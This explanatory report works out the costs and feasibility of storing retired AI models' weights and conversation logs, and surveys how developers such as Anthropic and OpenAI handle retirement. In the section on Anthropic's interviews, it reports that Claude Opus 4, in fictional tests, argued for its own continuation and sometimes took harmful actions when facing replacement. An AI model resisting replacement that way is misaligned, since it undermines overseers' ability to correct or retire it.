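# Storing AI models and conversations for possible later revival: costs and feasibility

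## What would have to be saved, and why save it?

Storing an AI model for possible revival means keeping the files needed to run it again after its developer has withdrawn it. Developers replace their models often, but researchers may want to study the old ones, and some users still prefer them. Some philosophers and AI researchers, and a few developers, also think that AI systems may have interests that matter morally. If an old model turns out to have had such interests, whoever still holds its files can act on them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave risks to the models' welfare as one of its reasons for promising to preserve their weights, the files of learned numbers at the core of each model.

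It is an open question whether any present system has interests of this kind. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, write that it is "not obvious" whether present or near-term AIs are conscious to some degree. The case for saving does not require an answer, because nobody can undo a deletion, while a developer that keeps a file can still delete it later, when researchers may know more. Saad, in *Model weight preservation*, supports a general norm against irreversible actions for this reason, even though he doubts that stored weights directly benefit anyone much.

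Bostrom and Shulman give another reason to save AI systems. A developer may need to restrict an early system for public safety, and they think people might owe the system compensation for the restrictions. Compensating it immediately could be dangerous. Preserving a copy would let people take precautions now and compensate the system later, once tight control is no longer needed.

Keeping models has downsides too. Storage costs money every year, and a thief could take a dangerous model from an archive. Saad finds the worry about theft fairly compelling, and thinks a promise to preserve weights is more credible if it includes exceptions for safety.

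### What a model and a conversation consist of

Suppose Ana spends three weeks translating her grandmother's letters with a chat model, in one long conversation that she reopens most evenings. Half a year after she finishes, the developer retires the model, which means it ends public access and points users to a newer one. The developer may keep the retired model's files for decades or erase them the same day.

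Ana's answers came from a set of *weights*, the numbers the model learned in training, which are stored as a file. Each number is a *parameter*, and large models in 2026 have from hundreds of billions to several trillion of them. The weights determine how the model behaves only in combination with its design, which sets how the numbers are used in the calculation, and the code that runs the calculation. A useful archive would have to hold all three, so Saad uses "weight preservation" as shorthand for keeping them all.

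The weights reached their final values over a long period of training, during which the developer saved *checkpoints*, copies of the model at particular moments, partly as insurance against crashes. A checkpoint often comes with the *optimizer state*, extra numbers that the training program needs to resume exactly where it stopped but that aren't needed to run the model. Other organisations may then have trained the finished model further for their own purposes, producing *fine-tuned versions*. A translation agency, for example, might have trained it on old family correspondence and stored the result as an *adapter*, a small file of changes that turns the base model into the agency's version.

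Ana's conversation is an *instance*, meaning one running conversation or task carried out by a model. Many thousands of other instances used the same weights during the same evenings without changing them. Whatever a current model picks up from Ana also stays outside its weights. Saad contrasts this with human conversation, which strengthens or weakens connections in the brain.

The conversation is kept in two places, a temporary cache and a stored log. The model processes text in *tokens*, units of about four characters of English. For each token, it computes intermediate results that it will need again for every later token, and it keeps them in memory as the *key-value cache* to avoid recomputing them. The cache is the closest thing the conversation has to a working state. After Ana closes her laptop, the operator typically clears it to make room for other users. When she returns, the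 servers rebuild a cache from the *conversation log*, the stored text of the conversation and everything else the model received or produced in it. Ana's log would include the letters she uploaded and any instructions from the developer that she never saw.

These things differ greatly in size. One byte holds about one letter of plain English text. A gigabyte is a billion bytes, and the terabyte, petabyte and exabyte are each a thousand times larger than the unit before. If Ana's conversation ran to 100,000 tokens, its text would take up about 400,000 bytes, less than a thousandth of a gigabyte. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, about five million times as much. A petabyte could hold 500 such models, and an exabyte could hold half a million, or the text of 2.5 trillion conversations as long as Ana's.

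### Bostrom and Shulman's ranked proposal

Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman drafted their proposal in 2020, when both worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They offer it "very tentatively", within a long list of propositions that they are not ready to endorse officially. For the most advanced AIs of the day, they recommend keeping enough information in permanent storage to allow later reconstruction, so that people in the future could revive these systems, expand them and improve their existences. They rank the ways of doing so from best to worst:

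1. **The full state at every step.** The developer saves the complete state of every running copy at every moment of its operation. In Ana's case this means a snapshot after each token. Bostrom and Shulman call it the ideal, but think it "probably prohibitively expensive".
2. **The full end state of every instance.** The developer saves the complete state once, at the point where the instance terminates. For Ana this is the key-value cache as it stood after the last letter, stored alongside the weights.
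3. **Enough to re-derive the end state exactly.** If end states are too expensive, the developer keeps the ingredients from which a later computer could reproduce them without error. Bostrom and Shulman mention the pre-trained model, the training data, the random seeds (the starting numbers for any random choices) and other inputs, down to the user's keystrokes.
4. **The closest replication possible.** Failing all that, the developer keeps as much information as it can, so that a later attempt comes very near to the original. An incomplete log of Ana's conversation, with the right weights, would fall here.

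The wording has to cover AI systems of every design, including agents that learn in virtual worlds and overwrite their own memory as they go. The final state of such an agent may reveal little about its earlier states. An ordinary language model, however, adds new entries to its cache and normally leaves the earlier ones unchanged. The cache at the end of a conversation therefore contains the cache as it stood at each previous point, unless the operator has cut or condensed the text to save space. For most chats, saving the final state captures nearly everything that step-by-step snapshots of the cache would add.

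Exactly re-deriving a chat model's past computation also looks easier than the list of ingredients suggests. The log records the tokens the model produced, so the random seeds aren't needed to recover them, and the training data isn't needed if the archive holds the finished weights. It is still uncertain whether a different machine, running the same text through the same weights years later, would produce exactly the same numbers.

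Bostrom and Shulman suggest measuring the cost of backup against the cost of running the AI, and think it may be morally reasonable to spend "perhaps on the order of 0.1%" of the budget on storage. They give no derivation, so the figure is best read as a guess at what a conscientious developer could spend and barely notice. They add that storage would also provide records for historians, a way to repeat old research, and systems that could be useful for AI safety.

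Anthropic spent about $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or 58% of its revenue, according to Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report on the amended prospectus for the company's stock-market listing. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) gives the same share, which is consistent with the $17 billion of quarterly revenue reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). One thousandth of $9.9 billion is $9.9 million a quarter, or roughly $40 million a year at that pace.

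A storage budget set at 0.1% of compute spending could change quickly. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts the cost of compute at $5.6 billion for the second quarter, which would have meant a storage budget of about $22 million a year. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the total for the first half of the year, and the third quarter alone cost more than that. Higher prices account for part of the increase. Caijing reports that $5 billion of the third-quarter cost went on short-term computing capacity, which the company says "currently costs significantly more" than what it buys under multi-year contracts (Nolan). A storage budget tied to spending would therefore rise with the price of chips, even if the number of conversations stayed the same.

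Bostrom and Shulman's rule concerns the cost of running the AI, but Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense includes spending beyond serving customer requests, according to Sacra, an investor-research site. For Anthropic at its third-quarter pace, $40 million a year is therefore closer to a ceiling than to a midpoint.

Storing a conversation costs money every year, whereas running it costs money only once, and Bostrom and Shulman leave this further difficulty open. If a developer has a constant $40 million a year for storage, and each year's records cost $8 million a year to keep, the old records use up the whole budget after five years. In the sixth year the developer must discard something or pay more. Falling storage prices or growth in spending would postpone that point. Alternatively, the developer could treat the 0.1% as an endowment, set aside when the conversation takes place.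 If Ana's three weeks cost $5 of computing, half a cent would have to pay for her records for as long as anyone wants to keep them.

### The model, the conversation or the machine?

How far down the ranking a developer can afford to go matters only if the ranking lists the right things to save, and that depends on what one thinks might have interests. Saad takes three candidates from the philosopher David Chalmers, who has asked what a person talks to when talking to a language model. The first is the model, which every user shares. The second is the *thread*, the sequence of computations that makes up a single conversation. The third is the *hardware instance*, a particular machine with the model's weights loaded on it.

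In Ana's case, the three views require saving different things. Different machines, possibly in different cities, may have computed the answers she received over the three weeks, and each of them served strangers in between. If the model is what matters, one good copy of the weights might be enough. Someone who cares about the thread will also want the cache or the log of Ana's conversation. On the hardware view, the developer would have to keep the machines themselves, with the weights still on them. Saad does not dismiss this last view. A machine that keeps its weights is in some ways more stable than a brain, which replaces much of its material over a lifetime. He grants that a machine switching between thousands of conversations would have an incoherent mental life, if it had one at all, but sees no strong argument that this rules it out. But he thinks keeping all the machines would be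 prohibitively expensive, since the developer could not reuse them for its next model.

Saad bases his doubts about weights on a comparison with DNA. Suppose a man learns that after his death someone will use his stored DNA to create people with exactly his genes, who will lead excellent lives as compensation for whatever he suffered. He should not expect to wake up as one of them, and their lives do not compensate him. Saad thinks keeping a model's weights could easily be like this. He concedes that weights encode a model's psychology while DNA does not encode a person's, but he replies that if a distant galaxy contained a double with both his genes and his psychology, the double's existence would still not amount to his own survival. This reply is weaker than the DNA comparison in one respect, because nothing connects Saad with his double, whereas every copy of a model's weights descends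 from earlier copies. Saad discusses this connection later in the essay. If copies can in some sense survive through the original they came from, which he calls far from certain, a developer might do some good by preserving the first machine that held the weights and making all other copies directly from it.

Advocates of saving instances base their case on the differences between conversations. They imagine a company that sells household robots, all copied from one original. Each robot starts with the same mild temperament, then spends years in a different home. If these robots might be conscious, a company that kept the original and scrapped the rest could hardly claim to have looked after them. By the same reasoning, a developer that keeps a model's weights has done little for the instance that worked with Ana. These advocates want developers to save the text of every conversation they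 can, however trivial, with a pointer to the model that took part. They compare this to cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival, and think text is cheap enough to store that cost is no excuse. They also expect the policy to benefit instances in the present, since those that knew of it would know that the end of a conversation need not be final. Saad is sceptical, arguing that most of what could count as a model's psychology lies in its weights and that the text of a chat adds little. On his estimate, the archive would preserve little beyond what the weights already contained, except what Ana's instance had learned about her grandmother.

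Anima Labs, a group that opposes the withdrawal of models and has offered to help set up a foundation to preserve them, raises a different objection. In *On Deprecations*, Tessera and Janus (2025) accept that weights carry a model's character and assume that developers will keep them, but object that an archive leaves out the model's place in the world. A model in public use becomes part of working relationships, long-running projects and communities of users, which dissolve or reorganise when it is withdrawn. If the developer brought Ana's model back after ten years, she would have finished the letters long ago and taken up other tools. Tessera and Janus describe the revived model as a newcomer with the same weights. They add that a promise that someone could revive a model is worth little if nobody ever does. They care less about checkpoints for the same reason, since most pass their state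 on to the next stage of training and have had little contact with the outside world. No archive could meet this objection in full, because their preferred remedy is to keep models available to the public. They do accept that stored weights have real value, because they keep future instances possible.

Any plan for revival has to begin with the weights of the finished model, and the disagreement is about what else to keep. Without the original weights, Ana's log is a text that some other model could continue in its own manner. A key-value cache is useful only to the model that produced it, and on the hardware view a preserved machine matters only while the weights are still on it.

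## What does it cost to store one finished model?

Four numbers set the yearly cost of keeping a finished model:

*cost per year = parameters × bytes per parameter × copies × price per byte per year*

Storing three copies of a model with 2 trillion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, costs about $144. Nearly all of that is for the weights, because the description of the model's design and the code that runs it are tiny by comparison.

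### How large the file is

A computer can store each parameter in more or fewer bits, and eight bits make a byte. Sixteen bits, long the usual choice for large models, allow 65,536 patterns, while eight bits allow 256 and four allow only 16. Going from 16 bits to 4 makes the file about four times smaller and the model cheaper to run, but it rounds every number, so a weight of 0.0130 might become 0.0117. To limit the damage, 4-bit formats give each small block of weights a shared scaling factor, which fits the 16 patterns to the values in that block. The MXFP4 format adds one 8-bit factor for every 32 weights, so each weight takes 4.25 bits in total.

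Engineers call this rounding *quantization*, and some developers now build it into training so that the model adapts to it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its largest model with 4-bit weights through all the later stages, according to its *Kimi K3* model card. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, describes a similar step in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Neither model uses 4-bit numbers for everything. NVIDIA lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro as using 4-bit numbers in its "experts" and 8-bit numbers elsewhere.

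Experts are blocks of weights that the model uses selectively. For each token, Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts, and 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters. This saves computing but not storage, because the next token may need different experts, so the archive must hold all of them.

Kimi K3 was the largest downloadable model when it came out in July 2026 (Leung, 2026, *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*). Alibaba's Qwen group followed in August with a model of 2.4 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, and Mistral's Large 4, released in October, has 1 trillion (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

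| Model | Parameters | Size at 16 bits each | Size at 4 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 1.4 TB |
| Qwen3.8 | 2.4 trillion | 4.8 TB | 1.2 TB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 3.2 TB | 0.8 TB |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 2 TB | 0.5 TB |

These sizes are parameter counts multiplied by the space each parameter takes up. Real 4-bit files are somewhat larger because they also contain scaling factors and store some parts of the model with more bits per parameter.

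OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models. These models probably have between 1 and 10 trillion parameters, since 10 trillion is more than three times the size of Kimi K3. At 16 bits per parameter, each would take up 2 to 20 terabytes.

An archive should hold both the original weights and the version that people used. If Ana's developer trained the model in 16 bits and served it in 4, the rounded weights produced her translations. Storing them avoids having to repeat the rounding later, which would require the same software and settings. The original can't be recovered from the rounded weights, because many different 16-bit numbers round to the same 4-bit number. Researchers who want to train the model further, or to find out what the rounding changed, would start from the original.

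Outsiders sometimes can't get a model's original weights. Moonshot AI, for example, may well hold a more precise copy of *Kimi-K3* than the 4-bit version it released, because training with 4-bit weights normally keeps a more precise copy and rounds it again at every step. When a user in a discussion thread asked for a 16-bit version, others replied that none exists because the model was trained with 4-bit weights, which is probably too simple. The more precise copy would be worth archiving, but people talked to the 4-bit model.

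One model can also exist in several versions made by different companies. NVIDIA's *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B-NVFP4* (2026) is a separate 4-bit edition of Qwen's model. Someone who used "Qwen3.8" through a third party might have used either version, and an archivist could tell which only if the operator had kept a record. If the developer trained the model in 16 bits, storing a 4-bit version as well takes about a quarter more space.

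### The reference price

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells an archive service called S3 Glacier Deep Archive. The product page, *Amazon S3 Glacier storage classes*, lists it at $0.00099 per gigabyte per month, or $11.88 per terabyte per year, which rounds to a reference price of $12. A developer that already rents a lot of computing from Amazon might negotiate a lower price.

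The price is low because customers give up quick access. Rojas (2026) explains in *A hard drive sits in cold storage for $1 a month* that providers bet nobody will open most of what they store, so they can power the equipment down and handle requests in batches. Retrieving a file from Deep Archive takes 12 to 48 hours, a delay that hardly matters for a model that may wait decades for revival.

AWS already stores each Deep Archive file at several separate sites within one region. It designs the service for 99.999999999% durability. At that rate, a customer with ten million files should expect to lose about one every 10,000 years. This target does not cover an employee deleting the wrong folder, an unpaid bill, or Amazon closing the service. These risks are the reason to pay for three copies, preferably under separate accounts and with at least one outside Amazon.

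Tape and hard disks are harder to price, because the purchase is only part of the cost. AWS describes Deep Archive as significantly cheaper than keeping tape on one's own premises, but AWS has a commercial interest in that comparison. Tape cartridges need no power on the shelf and usually cost less per terabyte than disks. However, the machine that reads and writes them costs thousands of dollars, which is a small cost per model only when spread over a large archive. If a disk costs $30 per terabyte and its owner replaces it every five years, the hardware costs $6 per terabyte per year. A second disk, in case the first one fails, raises this to $12, before electricity and labour. On those assumptions, owning disks is no cheaper than renting space from AWS.

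Drives have become much more expensive in 2026. *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that hard disks and solid-state drives have both doubled in price because AI data centres need so much storage. *External Hard Drive Prices Have More Than Doubled in Under a Year* (Brosdahl, 2026) reports that manufacturers are serving data centres first, and that memory chip prices have also risen sharply.

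Companies that sell storage to businesses have also raised their prices. Kovar (2026), in *NetApp Raises Storage Prices, Keystone Rates By Up To 35 Percent*, reports that NetApp, a large American supplier, raised the prices of its disk-based systems by 10% on 31 October, and by a further 5% to 30% for those with the largest drives. In November, NetApp raised the price of one storage subscription by 17% and another by 35%.

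Archive prices have not followed so far. Rojas still put them near $1 per terabyte per month in late November. StorageNewsletter (2019) and Blocks and Files reported the same price when Amazon launched Deep Archive in spring 2019. The list price has not changed in more than seven years, so inflation has made the service cheaper in real terms. If Amazon passed on an increase like NetApp's 35%, the reference price would rise to about $16.

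Retrieving a model from the archive costs more than storing it there for a month. The standard retrieval fee is $0.02 per gigabyte, or $20 per terabyte, which is the basis for Rojas's figure of 20 times a month's storage. Retrieving a 4-terabyte model therefore costs $80, or $10 with the slower bulk option at $0.0025 per gigabyte. According to AWS's *Amazon S3* price list, the customer also pays ordinary storage rates for the temporary copy that a retrieval creates, about $90 if it stays available for a month. Moving the file to another Amazon region would add about $80, based on one of the company's pricing examples. Together, these charges come to less than $300, far less than the cost of the machines needed to run the model.

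These fees matter more for maintenance than for revival. A cautious archivist would want to read the copies back periodically to check for damage. Reading three 4-terabyte copies once a year would cost $30 at the bulk rate, plus a few dollars a day for each temporary copy. At the standard rate it would cost $240, which is more than the storage.

### One model, for a year or indefinitely

At 16 bits, a model with 2 trillion parameters takes up 4 terabytes. Three copies take up 12 terabytes and cost $144 a year at $12 per terabyte. Storing three copies of a 4-bit version as well raises the total to about $180. For models with 1 to 10 trillion parameters, three 16-bit copies cost between $72 and $720 a year. Under Bostrom and Shulman's 0.1% rule, Anthropic would have $40 million, enough to store three 16-bit copies of about 278,000 models with 2 trillion parameters for a year.

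A developer could also pay for the storage once, by setting up a fund. Suppose the fund earns 3% a year after inflation and the first bill arrives after one year. If the storage price keeps pace with inflation, the fund can pay out 3% of its value every year without shrinking in real terms, so it needs $144 divided by 0.03, or $4,800. If the price falls by 10% a year instead, the fund can shrink by 10% a year too, because each bill is smaller than the one before. It can then pay out 13% of its value each year, and $1,100 is enough. In general,

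*fund = first year's bill ÷ (real return + yearly fall in the real price)*

| What happens to the storage price | Fund needed for a $144 yearly bill |
|---|---|
| Falls 10% a year after inflation | $1,100 |
| Stays at $12 in cash, with 2% inflation | $2,900 |
| Keeps pace with inflation | $4,800 |
| Rises 1% a year faster than inflation | $7,200 |

If prices stopped falling, the fund would therefore cost about four times as much, but $4,800 is still a very small sum for a company that trains large models. Amazon's cash price has stayed the same since 2019, which most resembles the second row. If the price doubled next year and then kept pace with inflation, the fund would need $9,600. But if the price rose 3% a year faster than inflation forever, no fund earning 3% would be large enough.

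Labour is likely to cost more than storage. One or two hours of an engineer's time cost about as much as a year of storage for a 2-trillion-parameter model. Someone has to pay the bills, keep the accounts open and move the files when a provider shuts a service down. A developer that archives many models can spread this work across them, but an outside group saving a single model has to do all of it for that one model.

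Other published estimates are of the same order of magnitude. In a note to *Model weight preservation*, Saad reports asking three AI models what it would cost to store one copy of the weights of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. All three estimated less than $100 a year. Anthropic has not published the size of the file, so the models can't have known it, and their agreement is weak evidence. But at the reference price, $100 a year buys about 8 terabytes, enough for one copy of a 4-trillion-parameter model at 16 bits. The estimate holds unless Claude Sonnet 4.5 is larger than that.

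Advocates of requiring developers to prove that they still hold old models give a higher figure of $10,000 over thirty years with redundancy. That is $333 a year, compared with $144 for the 2-trillion-parameter example. A larger model or a faster class of storage could explain the difference. At the reference price, $333 a year pays for three copies of a model with about 4.6 trillion parameters. The advocates also put the storage cost at well under 0.1% of the cost of training the model. The $4,800 fund is less than 0.1% of the training cost for any model that cost more than $4.8 million to train, and training a model with trillions of parameters costs far more.

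### Compressing the weights without loss

Quantization makes a model smaller by discarding information. *Lossless compression* also makes the file smaller, but the original can be recovered bit for bit.

The method works because 16-bit weights contain a lot of repetition. In the most common 16-bit format, one bit gives the sign, eight bits give the exponent (the rough size of the number), and seven give its remaining digits. Most weights in a trained model are small and similar in size, so a few exponents recur often. A compression program can assign short codes to the common exponents and long codes to the rare ones, which reduces the exponent from eight bits to about three on average. The sign and the digits look almost random, so the program leaves them uncompressed. Each weight shrinks from 16 bits to about 11, a saving of roughly 30%. ZipNN and DFloat11, two tools that work this way,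 saved about that much in tests on 16-bit models.

The three copies of the 2-trillion-parameter model would shrink from 12 terabytes to a little over 8, and the yearly bill would fall from $144 to about $99. Compression saves much less on a 4-bit model, because each number has only two exponent bits and the shared scaling factors have already removed much of the repetition.

For a single model, it is probably better to store the files uncompressed, because compressing all three copies would save only $45 a year and add risk. Whoever opens the archive in fifty years would need a working copy of the decompression program, and damage to one part of a compressed file can make the data after it unreadable. An archivist who still wants to compress could keep one copy uncompressed and compress the other two, which would save $30 a year.

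### Keeping the machines instead

The hardware view would require keeping the machines that run the model. Saad consulted three AI models, and by their estimates, keeping all the hardware that runs Claude Sonnet 4.5 would cost 1 million to 100 million times as much as storing one copy. If storing one copy costs $100 a year, keeping the hardware would cost $100 million to $10 billion a year.

We can check this against the cost of a single machine. Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), and one copy usually needs several working together. vLLM's *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B*, a setup guide from the makers of a widely used program for running models, describes a 4-bit copy on eight of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs and another configuration with 16 GPUs across two machines. Suppose an eight-GPU server costs $500,000, lasts five years and draws 14 kilowatts, with electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.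 That is $100,000 a year for the server and about $10,000 for electricity. The total of $110,000 a year is about 760 times the cost of three archived copies of a 2-trillion-parameter model.

The rest of the gap depends on how many servers run the model, which Anthropic does not disclose. At $110,000 each, $100 million a year would pay for about 900 servers, a believable number for a popular model. $10 billion a year would pay for about 91,000 servers, with more than 700,000 GPUs. A single model is unlikely to have used that much hardware, because Anthropic's total computing and infrastructure bill for the first half of 2026 was about $8.9 billion. A gap of six orders of magnitude therefore looks right and seven is possible, but eight is too high.

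Saad says the estimates leave out opportunity costs, the value of whatever else the machines could have done. The purchase price stands in for that value here, so excluding it leaves only the $10,000 of electricity and makes the upper figure even harder to believe. Using $10 billion of electricity a year would take a million servers drawing 14 gigawatts.

The developer could avoid the electricity bill by switching the machines off, but that may defeat the purpose, because GPUs hold the weights in memory that loses its contents without power. The server could reload the weights from its own disks, but someone who thinks a brain-like continuity of hardware matters would have to decide whether the interruption is harmless. Parts also fail, and after enough repairs the preserved machine might contain little of the original equipment.

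Saad suggests a cheaper option, preserving only the first machine that held the weights, and sees no downside to it. A large developer could afford one server at $110,000 a year, and the cost would fall as the machine aged and lost its value for other work. But it may be hard to say which machine was first. Training spreads a large model across thousands of GPUs, often with several copies of the weights in use, so the finished weights may first exist in many places at once.

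He also considers running the beginning or the end of every conversation on one preserved machine, so that all the threads share a part that survives. A shared beginning is technically easy, since the machine could process a standard opening once and pass the result to the others. A shared end is much harder, because the machine may have to process each conversation before continuing it. According to vLLM's figures, 16 GPUs running Qwen3.8 can process up to about 69,000 tokens a second, or 6 billion a day. That would be enough to process about 60,000 conversations the length of Ana's in full each day. A service with hundreds of millions of users would need many such machines, unless it passed on the key-value caches so that the preserved machine didn't have to process the text again.

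## Which models do developers keep after retiring them?

Storing a retired model costs a few hundred dollars a year, so any large developer can afford to keep every model it retires. Whether it does depends on its policy, and most of what outsiders know about these policies comes from Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, called the company's promise a step beyond anything he had seen from other AI labs.

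### What Anthropic promised

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of "all publicly released models" for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers all models "deployed for significant internal use moving forward".

The words "moving forward" make the scope of the commitment unclear. On the most natural reading, they limit only the second group, so the commitment covers every public model, however old, but not models that Anthropic used internally and dropped before November 2025. The words could also apply to the whole sentence, in which case the commitment might not cover 12 public model versions that Anthropic had already retired by then. Anthropic also says it will be able to make past models available again, which suggests that it still has the early ones, but the document does not list the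 weights the company holds.

Anthropic also doesn't define "significant" internal use. If a team trains a model to test a new method, runs it for a month and moves on, the promise probably doesn't cover that model. Anthropic doesn't mention abandoned training branches, checkpoints saved during training, or instances either. If Ana's model had been a Claude model, the promise would require Anthropic to keep the weights that produced her translations, but not her conversation.

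Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's promise protects the models only as long as the company exists. He thinks it would be practical for Anthropic to commit to finding a successor that would take over the weights if it closes and keep them private until release is safe. Without such an arrangement, the files could pass to creditors or a buyer who never promised to keep them.

Anthropic calls the commitment a "small and low-cost first step" but gives no figure. Its retirement record allows a rough check. *Model deprecations*, Anthropic's reference page for software developers, lists the date of every retirement. On 29 November 2026, the page's table of current and recent models marked six as retired, and the history below it listed 13 older ones, for a total of 19. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 the next day, bringing the total to 20.

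| Retired | Model versions | Number |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 1.0 to 1.3, Claude Instant 1.0 to 1.2 | 7 |
| July 2025 | Claude 2.0, Claude 2.1, Sonnet 3 | 3 |
| October 2025 | Two versions of Sonnet 3.5 | 2 |
| January to April 2026 | Opus 3, Sonnet 3.7, Haiku 3.5, Haiku 3 | 4 |
| June to August 2026 | Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 | 3 |
| 30 November 2026 | Sonnet 4.5 | 1 |

If each of the 20 had 2 trillion parameters, storing three copies of each would cost $2,880 a year in total at the reference price. Anthropic retired eight versions in 2026. At that pace it would have 260 after another thirty years, and storing them would cost about $37,000 a year. Newer models may be larger, but even ten times that amount would be trivial for the company. Mowshowitz assumes, and hopes, that Anthropic was already keeping its weights. If so, the promise added almost no cost, but the company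 would now have to break its word to delete them.

In the schedule, "retired" means only that requests to the model fail on the platforms Anthropic operates. Amazon and Google also sell access to Claude models through their own services and set their own retirement dates, so a model can stay in use there after Anthropic has withdrawn it.

### Interviews and the exception for Opus 3

Anthropic gives four reasons for reducing the harms of retiring models: some users value particular models, researchers lose the chance to study old ones, models have behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement, and retirement may affect the models' welfare. Anthropic calls the welfare reason the most speculative. In fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence, especially when the planned successor did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but sometimes took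 harmful actions when the test left it no ethical option. Anthropic hopes that treating retired models better will make future models less inclined to resist replacement.

Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retirement about its development and use, record any preferences about future models, and store the transcripts with the weights. It did not promise to act on the answers. In a trial with Claude Sonnet 3.6, the model's answers were broadly neutral about retirement and included requests for a standard interview procedure and more help for users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a support page for those users.

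Several people who talk to the models often doubted that the neutral answers were typical. Mowshowitz quotes one who wants trusted outsiders to run some of the interviews, because recent Claude models are more reserved with Anthropic's staff. Janus, of Anima Labs, says Sonnet 3.6 tends to avoid confusing subjects and develops strong preferences for continuity only once it has a working relationship with someone. Mowshowitz thinks a model adapts to both settings, and that a user can push it towards drama as easily as a company can push it towards calm. He therefore doesn't conclude that only outsiders see the real model, and he would collect many interviews from both settings.

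Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on schedule on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full procedure. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that Anthropic took the unusual steps of keeping the model available to all paying users of its chat service and offering access to outside software developers who apply. The company intends to grant most of these requests.

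The second decision followed from the interview, in which Opus 3 had expressed interest in sharing its reflections outside of answering people's questions. Anthropic suggested a blog, and the model agreed. The company said it would publish weekly essays for at least three months. It would review each essay but not edit it, and would veto one only for strong reasons. Anthropic concedes that the interview setting and a model's trust in the company can bias the model's answers.

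Anthropic chose Opus 3 because many users and researchers were fond of it and found it interesting to study. The company says it is not committing to do the same for every model. Less popular models get the same storage under the policy, but there is no assurance that anyone will run them again.

### OpenAI, GPT-4 and GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in spring 2025. In a farewell post reproduced by LatestLY, an Indian news site, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the company would keep the model's weights "on a special hard drive" for future historians. He was probably not describing the company's backup system, and a single drive would be a poor archive. The post commits OpenAI, at least informally, to keeping GPT-4 and eventually giving it to someone.

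The post didn't specify which version of GPT-4 he meant. OpenAI released several under that name, and some remained available through its API, the interface that lets other companies' software use the models. Three of them, including one from June 2023 and one from November 2023, were among the 17 model identifiers due to stop working on 23 October 2026, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026). A historian studying the first months of GPT-4 would want the version that people used then.

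OpenAI defines a model's "shutdown" as the point at which the model "no longer accepts requests through the standard API". This definition covers only access, so OpenAI could either keep or delete the model's files after shutdown. A company that spent heavily on a model has obvious reasons to keep a copy. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user asked the company to publish a clear policy on what happens to weights when it retires a model.

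The dispute over GPT-4o has put more pressure on OpenAI. The company withdrew the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Sherwood News' *OpenAI backtracks on plan to mothball old AI models after user outcry* reports that an employee had GPT-5 write a "eulogy" for the departing models during the launch broadcast. Users objected to the withdrawal, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It could do this quickly because it still had the weights and working software, which may not be true of a model that has been out of service for years.

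OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026. Business customers could keep using it in custom assistants until 3 April, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model*. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news report on the campaign to save the model, says OpenAI justified the removal by stating that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, or 100,000 of every 100 million daily users. Campaigners reply that this figure understates demand, because ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically for months and free users could not choose GPT-4o.

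The campaigners' demands have shrunk. They first wanted GPT-4o back in ChatGPT, and a petition for this had 23,930 signatures by October 2026. In early February, a second petition asked OpenAI to release the weights for non-commercial research, but it received only 472 signatures. In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights group called for the weights of the March 2025 version under a licence that permits almost any use. It argued that OpenAI's safety report had rated GPT-4o a low risk for cyberattacks, biological weapons and autonomous behaviour. The coalition asked OpenAI to at least promise not to delete the model if it was not ready to decide on release. OpenAI had not replied by 11 October, 量子位 reports.

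Such a promise would cost OpenAI almost nothing, so it is odd that the company has not answered. It may be cautious because families have sued it over GPT-4o's conversations with users, and a company in litigation may avoid saying what it keeps. It may also fear that a promise about one model would lead to demands about all the others.

OpenAI has published weights before, but the *gpt-oss* models it released in August 2025 were new models built for release. Releasing GPT-4o would mean publishing a former flagship product. Supporters of an October 2026 proposal say they want only the finished model, not the training data or methods. But the weights and the design needed to run them would reveal a good deal about how OpenAI builds its models.

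### Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

Google, like OpenAI, announces dates for ending service. AI Tools History Archive, a website that records changes to AI products, notes that Google set the shutdown of one version of its image generator Imagen 3 for 10 November 2025. Customers can learn from such a date when their software will stop working, but not whether Google keeps the model afterwards. The same is true of Google's main Gemini models, whose weights it does not publish, though it does publish the weights of a smaller family called Gemma.

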